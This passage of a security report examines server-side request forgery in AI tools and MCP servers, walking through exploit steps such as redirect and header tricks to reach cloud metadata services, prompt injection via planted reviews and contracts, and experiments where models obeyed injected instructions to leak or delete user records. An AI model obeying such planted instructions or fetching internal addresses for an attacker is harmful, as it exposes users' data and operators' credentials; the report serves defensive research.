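The flaw has a CVSS score of only 3.7 because the attacker learns little. The function passes the downloaded file to an image library, reads the dimensions and discards the rest. LangChain's developers added an address check, a 50-megabyte limit and an option to turn off image fetching.

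This check also had a gap because the code looked up the host name once to check it and again to fetch the image. An attacker who controls the name could make it resolve to a public address for the check and an internal one for the fetch. GCVE's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2026-41488, which the developers fixed in version 1.1.14 of the component. In its assessment, an attacker could at most infer from timing or errors whether an internal port was open.

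### Files in the Laravel AI SDK

Laravel is a framework for building websites in PHP, and its AI SDK connects those sites to language models. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports an SSRF flaw in version 1.0.0 of the SDK. Two of its adapters, which connect chat interfaces in the browser to the server, accepted messages with files attached. The browser could send a file's address instead of the file, and the server fetched the file without checking the address.

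The server then passed the reply to the model as a file attachment, so its contents could appear in the model's answer. This flaw could expose more than the ones in LMDeploy and LangChain because a file attachment does not have to be an image. If the model can read text files, an attacker could ask it to repeat an internal page word for word.

Even so, the flaw's CVSS score is 5.3, compared with 7.5 for the first LMDeploy flaw. To exploit either flaw, an attacker only needs to be able to send chat messages to the server, so the scores are a poor guide to how much the attacker can read.

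The SDK's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1. The new check covers every redirect and makes the server connect only to the address it has checked, which closes both gaps in the earlier repairs. Barnes notes that the flaw had no CVE number as of 30 September 2026, so security scanners that rely on those numbers might not detect it. Sites that couldn't upgrade could reject any message that gave a file's address.

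### Hosted assistant platforms

Hosted assistants run on the provider's machines, unlike LMDeploy, LangChain and Laravel, which companies install on their own. An SSRF flaw in a hosted assistant can therefore give an ordinary customer access to the provider's internal network.

The best-documented case is Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building chatbots. A customer can set up a chatbot to send a web request whenever a user types a certain phrase. The customer chooses the request's address and headers (labelled lines of information at the start of a request) in advance, so an attacker doesn't have to trick a model. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the security company's researchers used this feature to reach Microsoft's internal systems in 2024.

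Copilot Studio blocked direct requests to Azure's metadata service but followed redirects, so the researchers had it send a request to their own server, which redirected it to the metadata service. The metadata service rejects requests with a header that shows they have passed through a proxy, and Copilot Studio added that header automatically. But Copilot Studio also allowed line breaks inside the headers that customers wrote. The researchers used them to push the unwanted header into the body of the request, where the metadata service ignored it.

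The chatbot then displayed the machine's metadata in a chat message. The researchers used the same method to get an access token, which led them to the master keys of an internal Microsoft database. A firewall allowed connections to that database only from Microsoft's own addresses, but Copilot Studio had one. The researchers sent a database request through the chatbot, received a valid response, and concluded that they could read and change the data.

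The evidence of harm is much stronger for Microsoft Copilot Studio than for LMDeploy, because the flaw returned working credentials that gave access to another resource. Several customers shared the infrastructure, although Tenable saw no other customer's data. Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and noticed fixes by 18 July, according to its *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024). SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* gives the flaw's CVSS score as 8.5.

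OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users adapt to a particular purpose, had a similar problem. Their "Actions" feature contacts outside services at addresses that the GPT's creator supplies. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, found a way to use this feature to obtain an access token from Azure's metadata service. Krut says OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly fixed it. LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, also has an Actions feature. GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* records that by default the feature had no limits on which services it could contact, so agents could reach internal components installed alongside LibreChat.

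Microsoft has published two SSRF records for Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for running OpenAI's models. The first, in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53767* (2025), has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, and an attacker needed no account. MITRE's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that attackers could automate the attack. The second, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), has a score of 9.9, and an attacker needed an account with low privileges. Microsoft lists both as fully mitigated and not exploited. Neither record identifies the feature that sent the requests, so it may or may not have been an image loader. Three weeks after the second record, Microsoft published an SSRF record for a different service, *Azure AI Search Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026).

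## Server-side request forgery through the tools that agents call

An image loader usually discards any reply that isn't a picture. A tool that reads web pages for an AI agent returns text, so if it fetches an internal page or a credential, the model receives the full text.

### One call to a fetch tool

Suppose the web assistant gets its fetch_page tool from an MCP server. A call then works like this:

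1. When the client connects, the MCP server sends a list of its tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. The fetch_page tool takes one argument, a URL.
2. The client gives this list to the model along with the user's question.
3. The model writes a tool call containing a URL, and the client forwards it to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server passes the URL to an HTTP library, which looks up the host name and sends the request from the server's own machine.
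5. The MCP server converts the reply to text, often in a simple markup format called Markdown, and returns it as the tool's result.
6. The client adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything more. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

The model writes the URL in step 3 but may have copied it from the user, an uploaded document or a page it just fetched. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes two assumptions that often fail here: the application trusts the MCP server to limit what its tools can do, and the server trusts the application to have vetted the arguments. As a result, the URL may go unchecked.

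Some MCP servers communicate only with the client that started them, while others listen on a network port and can receive calls from other programs. The attacker's gain depends on where the server runs.

| Where the MCP server runs | What its requests can reach | Who may be able to call it |
|---|---|---|
| On a laptop, connected only to its client | Loopback services and the home or office network | The client, which a prompt injection may steer |
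| On a laptop, listening on a port | The same | Also other programs on the laptop, and nearby machines if the port is open to them |
| On a cloud machine | The metadata service and the company's private network | Anyone whom the network rules and login allow |
| In a cluster of containers | Other services in the cluster, and sometimes the metadata service | Other containers, including any that an attacker controls |

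GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes server-side request forgery in auth-fetch-mcp, a server with one tool for reading pages and another for downloading media. Neither tool checked the URLs it was given. On a cloud host, a caller could request credentials from the metadata service and receive them in the tool's result, or have the download tool save them to disk.

An attacker who is also the user, or who calls the server directly, can read any secret the tool returns. An attacker who only planted a hidden line in a document still has to get the secret out of the model's context, for instance by making the model put it in the URL of another fetch. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-65056* covers the earlier part of such an attack on mcp-webresearch, whose fetch tool operates a real browser. The tool checked the type of URL but not whether the address was private, so a prompt injection could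 bring internal pages and credentials into the model's context.

Browser tools can carry a further risk. Syed cites a public report about Microsoft's playwright-mcp, which may run with access to the user's own browser profile, so a page the tool opens may treat it as the signed-in user.

### Full URLs and parts of URLs

A tool that takes a full URL lets the caller choose the type of address, the machine, the port and the page. Other tools take only part of a URL, and the server builds the rest. In outline, the possibilities are:

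```
full URL:  fetch(url)
path:      fetch(join("https://api.example.com", path))
host:      fetch("https://" + host + "/v1/status")
header:    fetch(join(address in a request header, "/search"))
```

A tool that accepts only a path can still send a request to a machine the operator didn't choose, although this design looks safest because the operator sets the host. The chosen machine may redirect the request elsewhere. The tool may also join the path to the base URL using the usual rules for relative links, under which a path that begins with two slashes names a new machine. A tool that accepts a host lets the attacker choose the machine but gives them less control over which page is requested.

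A model normally writes a tool's arguments, but the client program writes the headers, so an attacker who uses a header usually needs a direct connection to the server.

### MarkItDown and tools that work as designed

Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents to Markdown, and its MCP server has a convert_to_markdown tool that takes a full address. According to Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, researchers found in January 2026 that the tool accepted internal addresses. When the server ran on an Amazon EC2 instance, a caller could use the tool to obtain the instance's temporary credentials. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* specifies that this applies to instances with the older version of Amazon's metadata service, which doesn't require a session token.

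The tool also accepts file:// addresses. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes how a program on the same machine could ask the tool for any file that the server process could read. OX Security reported this in December 2025. Microsoft replied that the tool was "working as designed" because MarkItDown has only the privileges of the user who starts it, its documentation states clearly that it has no login, and by default it accepts connections only from the same machine. As a remedy for the SSRF flaw, Bishop Fox recommends using the tool only over loopback.

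Microsoft's reply is fairly convincing for a malicious local program, which often runs as the same user and could read the files itself. It is less convincing if the server has access that the program lacks. It also doesn't address prompt injection, where the call comes from the legitimate client on the same machine, so restricting the server to the loopback address can't stop it. A document converter often processes files from strangers, which may contain such injections.

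A vendor could similarly argue that a tool for reading any page has to accept any URL, and that a developer may want it to open a test site on their own laptop. The disagreement is over whether "any page" includes internal ones. Bishop Fox argues that a tool meant for public web pages should have no access to internal addresses.

Public vulnerability records are inconsistent on this question. OX Security's report on MarkItDown received no CVE number, but mcp-markdownify-server, which does much the same job, has one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) covers a flaw that let a crafted prompt make three of the server's tools fetch a URL of the attacker's choice and return the response. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* doesn't resolve the question either, because its SSRF section covers clients that fetch sign-in addresses, not tools whose job is to fetch URLs.

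Developers of other tools have also defended them as being for local use. OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws* reports that the maintainers of Archon, a platform for managing AI agents, dismissed a report about stolen API keys because the program was "meant to just be a local app right now". This defence doesn't apply to hosted servers. Tenable reported an SSRF flaw in the Microsoft Learn MCP Server, which Microsoft runs at a public address so that agents can search its documentation.

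### A header that chose the destination in mcp-atlassian

A server meant for one developer may be open to others. The open-source server mcp-atlassian connects AI assistants to two Atlassian products, the task tracker Jira and the company wiki Confluence, but Atlassian does not make the server. It had more than 4 million downloads when Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* described two flaws in it. In HTTP mode, the server accepted connections on every network interface by default and required no login.

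The operator sets the addresses of the company's Jira and Confluence sites in advance, but the server also read these addresses from two headers in each incoming request and used them without checking. Anyone who could connect could therefore use this SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-27826, to make the server send its Jira requests to their own machine.

Bishop Fox points out that the flaw was in the middleware, which processes a request before any tool runs. A developer who reviewed only the tools and their arguments would have missed it. Pluto Security considered the flaw more useful to an attacker than prompt injection, which is indirect and works only if the model follows the injected instructions.

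The attacker had to supply their own access token, so the SSRF flaw alone didn't reveal the victim's Atlassian credentials. It was much more serious when combined with the attachment tools. The upload tool could read any file available to the server process and send it to the configured Confluence site, which was now the attacker's machine. The download tool had a separate flaw, CVE-2026-27825, that let it save an attachment anywhere the process could write. The attacker could take control of the computer by overwriting a file that it would later run.

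The two flaws have CVSS scores of 8.2 and 9.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-27826* (2026) bases the SSRF score on an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network, such as someone sharing a café's Wi-Fi or someone who already controls another container in the cluster. According to OSV, an attacker doesn't need the attachment tools to steal cloud credentials or to put their own text into tool results that a model reads.

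Version 0.17.0 came out on 24 February 2026, two weeks after Pluto Security first contacted the project. It blocks requests to internal addresses, including those reached by redirect, and lets the operator set an allowlist of domains. Without the optional allowlist, a request to an attacker's machine at a public address would presumably still pass the check.

Pluto Security had seen no attacks when it published its report, which the security company Arctic Wolf dates to 27 February. The copy of mcp-atlassian on Docker Hub, a widely used library of software, remained vulnerable until 3 March, so for four days people who installed it from there got a version whose flaws were already public.

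### Google's path and JPMorgan's second tool

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets agents query databases and web services. An attacker can exploit its SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-14540, by supplying only a path. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, the Toolbox already cleaned up the values it received, but the HTTP client in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 did not check the IP address it was about to contact or properly limit redirects. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) describes two methods of attack, triggering a redirect on the intended site or replacing the destination directly. The crafted path can come from an attacker or from a prompt built on malicious data.

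To exploit a redirect, an attacker needs a page on the intended site that forwards visitors to an address given in the URL. Many sites have such a page, for example to count clicks or to return users to their previous page after login. An operator who connects the Toolbox only to a trustworthy site could therefore still be exposed. Bishop Fox describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw, an agent program that followed redirects without checking them when it downloaded plugins.

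OSV published the record on 31 July 2026, with a score of 8.0. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and guards against host names that resolve to a different address after the check. Google's advisory credits Syed with the discovery.

Syed also reported a flaw in an MCP server that JPMorgan Chase published for searching documentation. One of the server's two tools for fetching content accepted only addresses on an allowlist of domains, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services (AWS) project that never fetched a caller's URL, so a security review of the original code wouldn't have revealed the problem. Stanciuc's account relies on Syed, who rates the flaw as medium severity and says JPMorgan confirmed and fixed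 it.

### When the server chooses where the client connects

A malicious MCP server can also make the client send unwanted requests, through the process for signing in. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain an access token from a login service without handling the user's password. Jones, Hunt and Parecki, in *RFC 9728*, define a document that tells a client where to find the right login service. The client normally obtains it as follows:

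1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token.
2. The server rejects the request with the error code 401 and may include a header containing the address of the document.
3. The client fetches the document, which names one or more login services.
4. The client contacts a login service for its technical details, and the sign-in begins.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to use the address in the server's response header if there is one. A malicious server can therefore supply an internal address, which the client contacts before the user has signed in or the model has called a tool.

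In *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, Elliot Belt, the alias of security tester Felix Billières, demonstrated server-side request forgery with the official Python library for MCP and identified similar code in the TypeScript library. Belt set up a test client to contact only port 8080 on the same machine. The malicious server listening there replied with an address at port 8888, and the client immediately sent a request to that address. Belt concludes that Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code are also vulnerable because they use these libraries, but the demonstration involved only the test client.

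The attack is normally blind, because the internal service replies to the client and not to the malicious server. Belt warns that credentials could appear in the client's logs if a developer turns on detailed logging. The risk is greatest for clients on cloud machines, since a laptop usually has no metadata service.

Belt argues that this is a bug, not a design choice. According to Belt, the specification requires the document to be on the same server as the MCP service. The library checks whether the document matches the server, but only after fetching it. Belt recommends comparing the address in the header with the MCP server's address before fetching anything.

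This argument has weaknesses. The sign-in discovery rules contain no same-server requirement in either the 2026 specification or the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025). The existing function examines the document's contents, so a client can use it only after fetching the document. A separate check on the address is missing.

Belt's repair would stop the request in step 3, but contrary to Belt's claim, it would not block "every variant". A malicious server could host the document itself, pass the comparison, and name an internal machine as the login service. The client would then contact that machine in step 4. The attacker would have less control over this request than over the one in step 3, because the client adds a standard path to the address. Requiring the login service to be on the same server would not be workable, because the specification allows a separate organisation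 to run it.

Belt reported the flaw to Anthropic, which created MCP, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. Belt takes this as confirmation that the flaw is real and that work on it is under way, though no fix was public when Belt published the details. The closure shows that someone else had reported the same problem, but it doesn't show what Anthropic had decided to do about it.

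MCP's security guidance requires developers of clients that run on servers to consider SSRF and take suitable precautions. It recommends that clients refuse private addresses and check redirects, and that operators consider sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-45609* treats the failure of a framework called mcp-security to follow this guidance as a vulnerability in its own right.

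The same mistake occurred in ToolHive, a program for running and managing MCP servers. According to Miggo's *Security Advisory*, a code scanner had flagged the unsafe requests, but the developers had suppressed its warnings, saying the address came "from internal config". It actually came from the remote MCP server, which ToolHive's security model treats as untrusted.

Besides sign-in addresses, a malicious server can supply addresses in the schema that describes the form of a tool's results. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* records that affected versions of the Python library followed web and file addresses in such schemas, so a server could make the client request an internal page or read a local file.

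A related flaw in the official MCP Python library could let a malicious server obtain the client's login credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that the library could send them to an address the attacker controlled. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain a fix, but it doesn't protect two of the library's sign-in components until the developer also specifies the expected login service.

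### Whether the flaw is structural

In May 2026 Syed argued that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would therefore all produce it. By October, five organisations had fixed such flaws after Syed reported them: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed took these cases as confirmation of the argument.

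Unrelated projects have had the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10662* (2026) describes how blender-mcp, a server for 3D-modelling software, fetched a ZIP file from whatever address the caller supplied.

The prediction is a weak test, however, because ordinary omissions in young software would produce the same result. LangChain and Copilot Studio had SSRF flaws that did not involve MCP. Akamai also found other old mistakes in three unrelated MCP servers, for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and an Alibaba database service. These included SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data, but few people would conclude that MCP is structurally prone to SQL injection. The JPMorgan case also looks like an omission, since the developers had already put the right check in the neighbouring tool.

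Readers can't tell how common the flaw is from five confirmed reports without knowing how many servers Syed examined. Surveys such as Sun and colleagues' scan of almost 40,000 repositories provide larger samples, but testing Syed's claim would require a comparison with equally new software that fetches URLs without MCP.

Bishop Fox calls SSRF flaws "natural byproducts" of systems whose main purpose is to retrieve data and call other services. A typical MCP server has more opportunities for SSRF than a calculator app, and the arguments it receives may come from a model that has just read untrusted text. But using MCP doesn't make SSRF unavoidable. AWS's documentation server never fetched a URL supplied by the caller, and Google fixed its Toolbox without any change to the protocol.

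The best evidence for a structural problem comes from sign-in discovery, which is not among Syed's five cases. The specification requires the client to fetch data from an address that the server chose during this step, so any client that follows the rule has the flaw unless its developers add a check. This probably explains why the same flaw appeared in the official libraries, ToolHive and mcp-security. Login services face a similar risk under one method of registering clients, because they fetch a document from an address that an unknown client supplied. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* therefore advises developers of login services to consider SSRF.

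### Syed's draft and protocol pivoting

Syed's *Security Considerations* paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Syed submitted it as an individual in June 2026, so it doesn't represent the IETF's position. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one is due to expire on 3 December 2026.

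The draft attributes the flaws to a gap in the MCP specification, which Syed claims contains no binding security requirements. The specification in fact has many, including a rule that servers must verify that an access token was issued for them. But its requirements and advice on SSRF concern the sign-in process, so Syed is right that there is no equivalent rule for tools that fetch URLs. The draft proposes that an MCP server must check the IP address at the moment it connects and should not follow redirects by default.

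Syed's draft offers limited original evidence. Its SSRF examples come from other people's public reports, including several about a fetch server in the MCP project's own collection. Syed built a scanner, mcp-safeguard, which tests servers with a harmless address, a redirect to a restricted address and the address of the metadata service. It detected SSRF in deliberately vulnerable test servers, but Syed makes no claim about its accuracy on servers in real use.

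The draft also describes "protocol pivoting", where an attacker uses influence over one agent protocol to act through others. In the web assistant, the attack could proceed like this:

1. The assistant reads the hidden line in the supplier's contract.
2. It follows the line's instructions and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service.
3. It passes a task to a second agent through another protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A). The second agent trusts the task because it came from the company's own assistant.
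4. The second agent negotiates with an outside company under the assistant's identity.

Syed argues that defences designed for one protocol at a time won't stop this attack. That seems plausible for the last two steps, since the second agent receives a properly formed request from a known partner, with no sign that the supplier is behind it. But Syed describes the attack without demonstrating it and calls it an area for further analysis. The earlier steps are an ordinary prompt injection followed by an ordinary tool call. If the assistant doesn't follow the hidden line, the attack never reaches the second agent. A fetch tool that refuses internal addresses would block the request in step 2, but the assistant could still pass the attacker's instructions to the second agent.

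## Whether models refuse to fetch internal addresses

A model that recognises an internal address may decline to request it, so the fetch tool never runs. Developers can encourage this with rules in the prompt, and AI companies train their models to ignore instructions hidden in documents and web pages. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle to test how well such refusals prevent SSRF.

### The TicketOracle experiment

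TicketOracle has a database of concerts, ticket prices and user reviews. Its chatbot has one tool, which sends a GET request to any URL and returns the start of the reply. The application deliberately does not check URLs. An administrative interface on the same machine lists users' addresses and phone numbers, and can delete users and events. The interface accepts only loopback connections, which the chatbot's tool can make.

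The attacker can send chat messages and post reviews, has no password, and guesses conventional addresses for administrative pages. In four scenarios the attacker writes to the chatbot directly:

- **Port probing:** the attacker asks the chatbot to contact a port on its own machine, and infers from the answer whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak:** the chatbot fetches the list of users and repeats it.
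- **Deletion:** the chatbot fetches an address that deletes a record, then reports the confirmation.
- **Blind deletion:** the effect is the same, but the page that comes back is empty.

In the fifth scenario, the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asks what people thought of the concert.

The attacker always supplies the full URL, so the model only has to decide whether to pass it on. In one published example, the attacker claims to be working in a maintenance mode that TicketOracle's engineers have authorised.

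Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in April 2026, with ten trials for each scenario. They used two system prompts, which are the operator's standing instructions to the model. The first set no limits on URLs. The second listed the permitted URL patterns and event names and told the model to refuse anything else. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review, no rules | Planted review, with rules |
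|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four direct columns are for the prompt without rules. With the rules in place, every direct attack failed against every model.

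### Uneven refusals

Without rules, about half of the direct attempts succeeded (143 of 280), but results varied widely by model. Every direct attempt succeeded against Llama 3.3, and none succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro resisted every attempt at port probing and blind deletion, but it leaked user records in seven trials and deleted a record in all ten.

The refusals don't match the amount of harm a request could cause. Ordinary deletion succeeded most often, in 50 of 70 trials, and blind deletion least often, in 24, although both can remove the same data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't explain this gap, but the wording of the requests may matter more than their consequences.

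Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 obeyed nearly every direct request but never obeyed the planted review. The two kinds of test probably measure different abilities. In the direct scenarios without rules, the operator had not forbidden any address, so a model had to work out for itself that an administrative page was off limits. It could resist the planted review just by treating it as text to summarise.

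Except in blind deletion, where a log file recorded each request, a trial counted as a success only if the model both made the request and repeated the result to the user. A score of zero could therefore also mean that the model fetched the user records but did not report them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say, however, that Claude never ran the fetch.

In the published example of the planted review, the chatbot gave the phone numbers to the innocent user, so the attacker would still have needed a way to collect them. An attacker who planted an instruction to delete a record would not need to collect anything.

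### What the written rules changed

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the rules' success to an allowlist that catches forbidden URLs before the model can reason about them. But this allowlist was text in the prompt, and the model had to compare each URL with it. The tool would still have fetched any address the model passed to it.

In the test with rules, the planted review was worded as a system update adding the administrative address to the list. Llama accepted this in all ten trials. The review could not have changed a list in the program's code.

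Llama's failures on the planted review rose from six of ten trials to all ten when the rules were added, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening amplified the attack. The experiment can't establish that, because the review changed along with the prompt. The false update in the new review may have been more persuasive than the earlier text. Testing the new review with the old prompt would have separated the two effects. With so few trials, the difference could also be due to chance. If the four unsuccessful attacks were distributed at random among the twenty trials, all four would fall in the same group of ten about 9% of the time.

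GPT-oss, by contrast, improved from five failures to none. The rules may have helped it, or the false update may have looked more suspicious than the original review. The evidence for the perfect record against direct attacks is also incomplete, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report no direct message that used the same false update.

Newer models can also break a written rule. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 as a sales assistant whose system prompt required it to treat records as passive data and never follow instructions in them. One record contained a note with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals, and the model followed it. Reco's example doesn't show how often this happens.

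### How much ten trials can show

All ten trials of a scenario ran in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. A model that has just refused a request will probably refuse it again, and one that has complied may keep complying. Claude's refusals to probe a port became shorter with each repetition, going from long explanations to nearly single words. The ten results may therefore provide little more information than results from one or two separate conversations.

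Zero successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence even if the attempts had been independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.26, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

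More trials don't help if the test is unrealistic. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, first screened 21 leading models and found no data theft in 210 runs, which puts an upper bound of 1.43% on the theft rate. But the agents had no malicious document to retrieve in that screen. When the researchers added one, each of the four Gemini models from the screen leaked data, in anywhere from one to all ten of its ten runs.

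TicketOracle's attacks were real, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to optimise them. They stopped after finding that simple commands to ignore previous instructions no longer worked reliably on the newer models, whereas an attacker would have no reason to stop there.

How often prompt injection succeeds against Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's own tests, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

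### Results on newer models

The seven models are no longer the newest. Anthropic, for example, released a later model in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Tests on models released since TicketOracle cover prompt injection in general, not requests to internal addresses, but they measure the same tendency to act on an attacker's text.

The best models now do very well against fixed sets of known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks written by participants in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's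 own software.

These scores depend on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder reports 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. Anthropic's later document reports 4.8% for the same model, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios were added. Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can create a false sense of security.

Attackers that adapt succeed much more often. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios against a Gray Swan program that had learned to attack earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts per scenario, the program succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced this to 18. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact scenario and repeated attempts may expose them.

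A model might resist an injected instruction because it ignores instructions that come from documents, or because it would follow them but recognises that a particular action is harmful. To try to separate these reasons, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the attacker harmless goals in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). In one of their 100 scenarios, the user asks for a tutoring session and the attacker uses injected text to try to make the model record a blood pressure reading.

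The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents, another copy of Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 1% each. Within the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario but resisted its own copy in only 87%, so a perfect result can reflect a weak attacker.

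Models might do better against SSRF than in this test, because a request for a list of users at a loopback address looks more suspicious than a blood pressure reading. But an attacker can make the request look relevant to the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that inject an unrelated goal with attacks that inject a wrong answer or action close to the task. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within three attempts on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents with tools.

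| Model | Unrelated goal | Goal close to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% |

In TicketOracle, a user who asked about a concert had no need for the administrators' phone numbers. A review that described an internal address as the archive of older reviews would be more relevant to the user's request, and a model might be less likely to refuse to fetch the address.

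Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that newer models have stronger safeguards, and the two models with perfect scores fit that view. Other tests don't show a consistent pattern. In *INFUSE* (2026), which also tests indirect injection, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but against the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Gray Swan's adaptive program succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 7 of the 40 coding scenarios, far fewer than against Fable 5.1.

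### Refusal as one layer of defence

Refusal can't prevent requests that don't depend on the model, such as those from LMDeploy's image loader. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a similar problem in Aider, a popular coding agent. A malicious project file presented the address of a cloud metadata service as internal documentation, and the user's instructions asked Aider to fetch it. Aider's code found the URL in the message and asked the user to confirm the request, which the user had little reason to refuse. The code then sent the request without checking the destination or giving the model a chance to refuse.

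When protection relies on the model refusing to fetch an internal address, it depends on which model is used. TicketOracle's operator could lose that protection by switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to Llama 3.3, without changing the application.

Refusal is still useful. An attacker who hides text in a document often gets one attempt per reader and can't see why it failed, so reducing the success rate of a single attempt from near certainty to 1% would prevent most of the harm. Written rules take only a few lines of text, and in TicketOracle they stopped direct attacks even against Llama. A model can also judge a request by its purpose, so it might refuse to fetch a public URL that contains a stolen password, which an address check would allow.

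Stricter models can be less useful, and an attack that steals nothing may still stop the assistant from completing the user's task. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material it was given contained an attack.

Both research groups recommend additional layers of defence. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not depend on training the model alone, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian treat prompt rules as a guardrail, with the main checks in the application and the network. Ready-made filters may not be enough. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the filters in Guardrails AI, a toolkit for checking model inputs and outputs, and found that most did not apply to the web attacks they studied.

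The software developer Simon Willison explains that Claude's web-fetching tool can open only the exact URLs that the user typed or that its search tool returned. This rule should block an internal address that appears only in a planted review, even if the model tries to fetch it. It would not by itself stop an attacker who types the address into the chat, and a researcher, Ayush Paul, has found a flaw in the design. For TicketOracle, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian propose that the model supply only the name of a concert and the application build the URL.

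## Checking addresses and limiting outbound traffic

Code in the fetcher can block requests to internal addresses regardless of the model's output, and an image loader can use the same check. The simplest version searches the URL for strings such as "localhost", "127.0.0.1" and "169.254.169.254", but this is easy to bypass.

### Why checking the text fails

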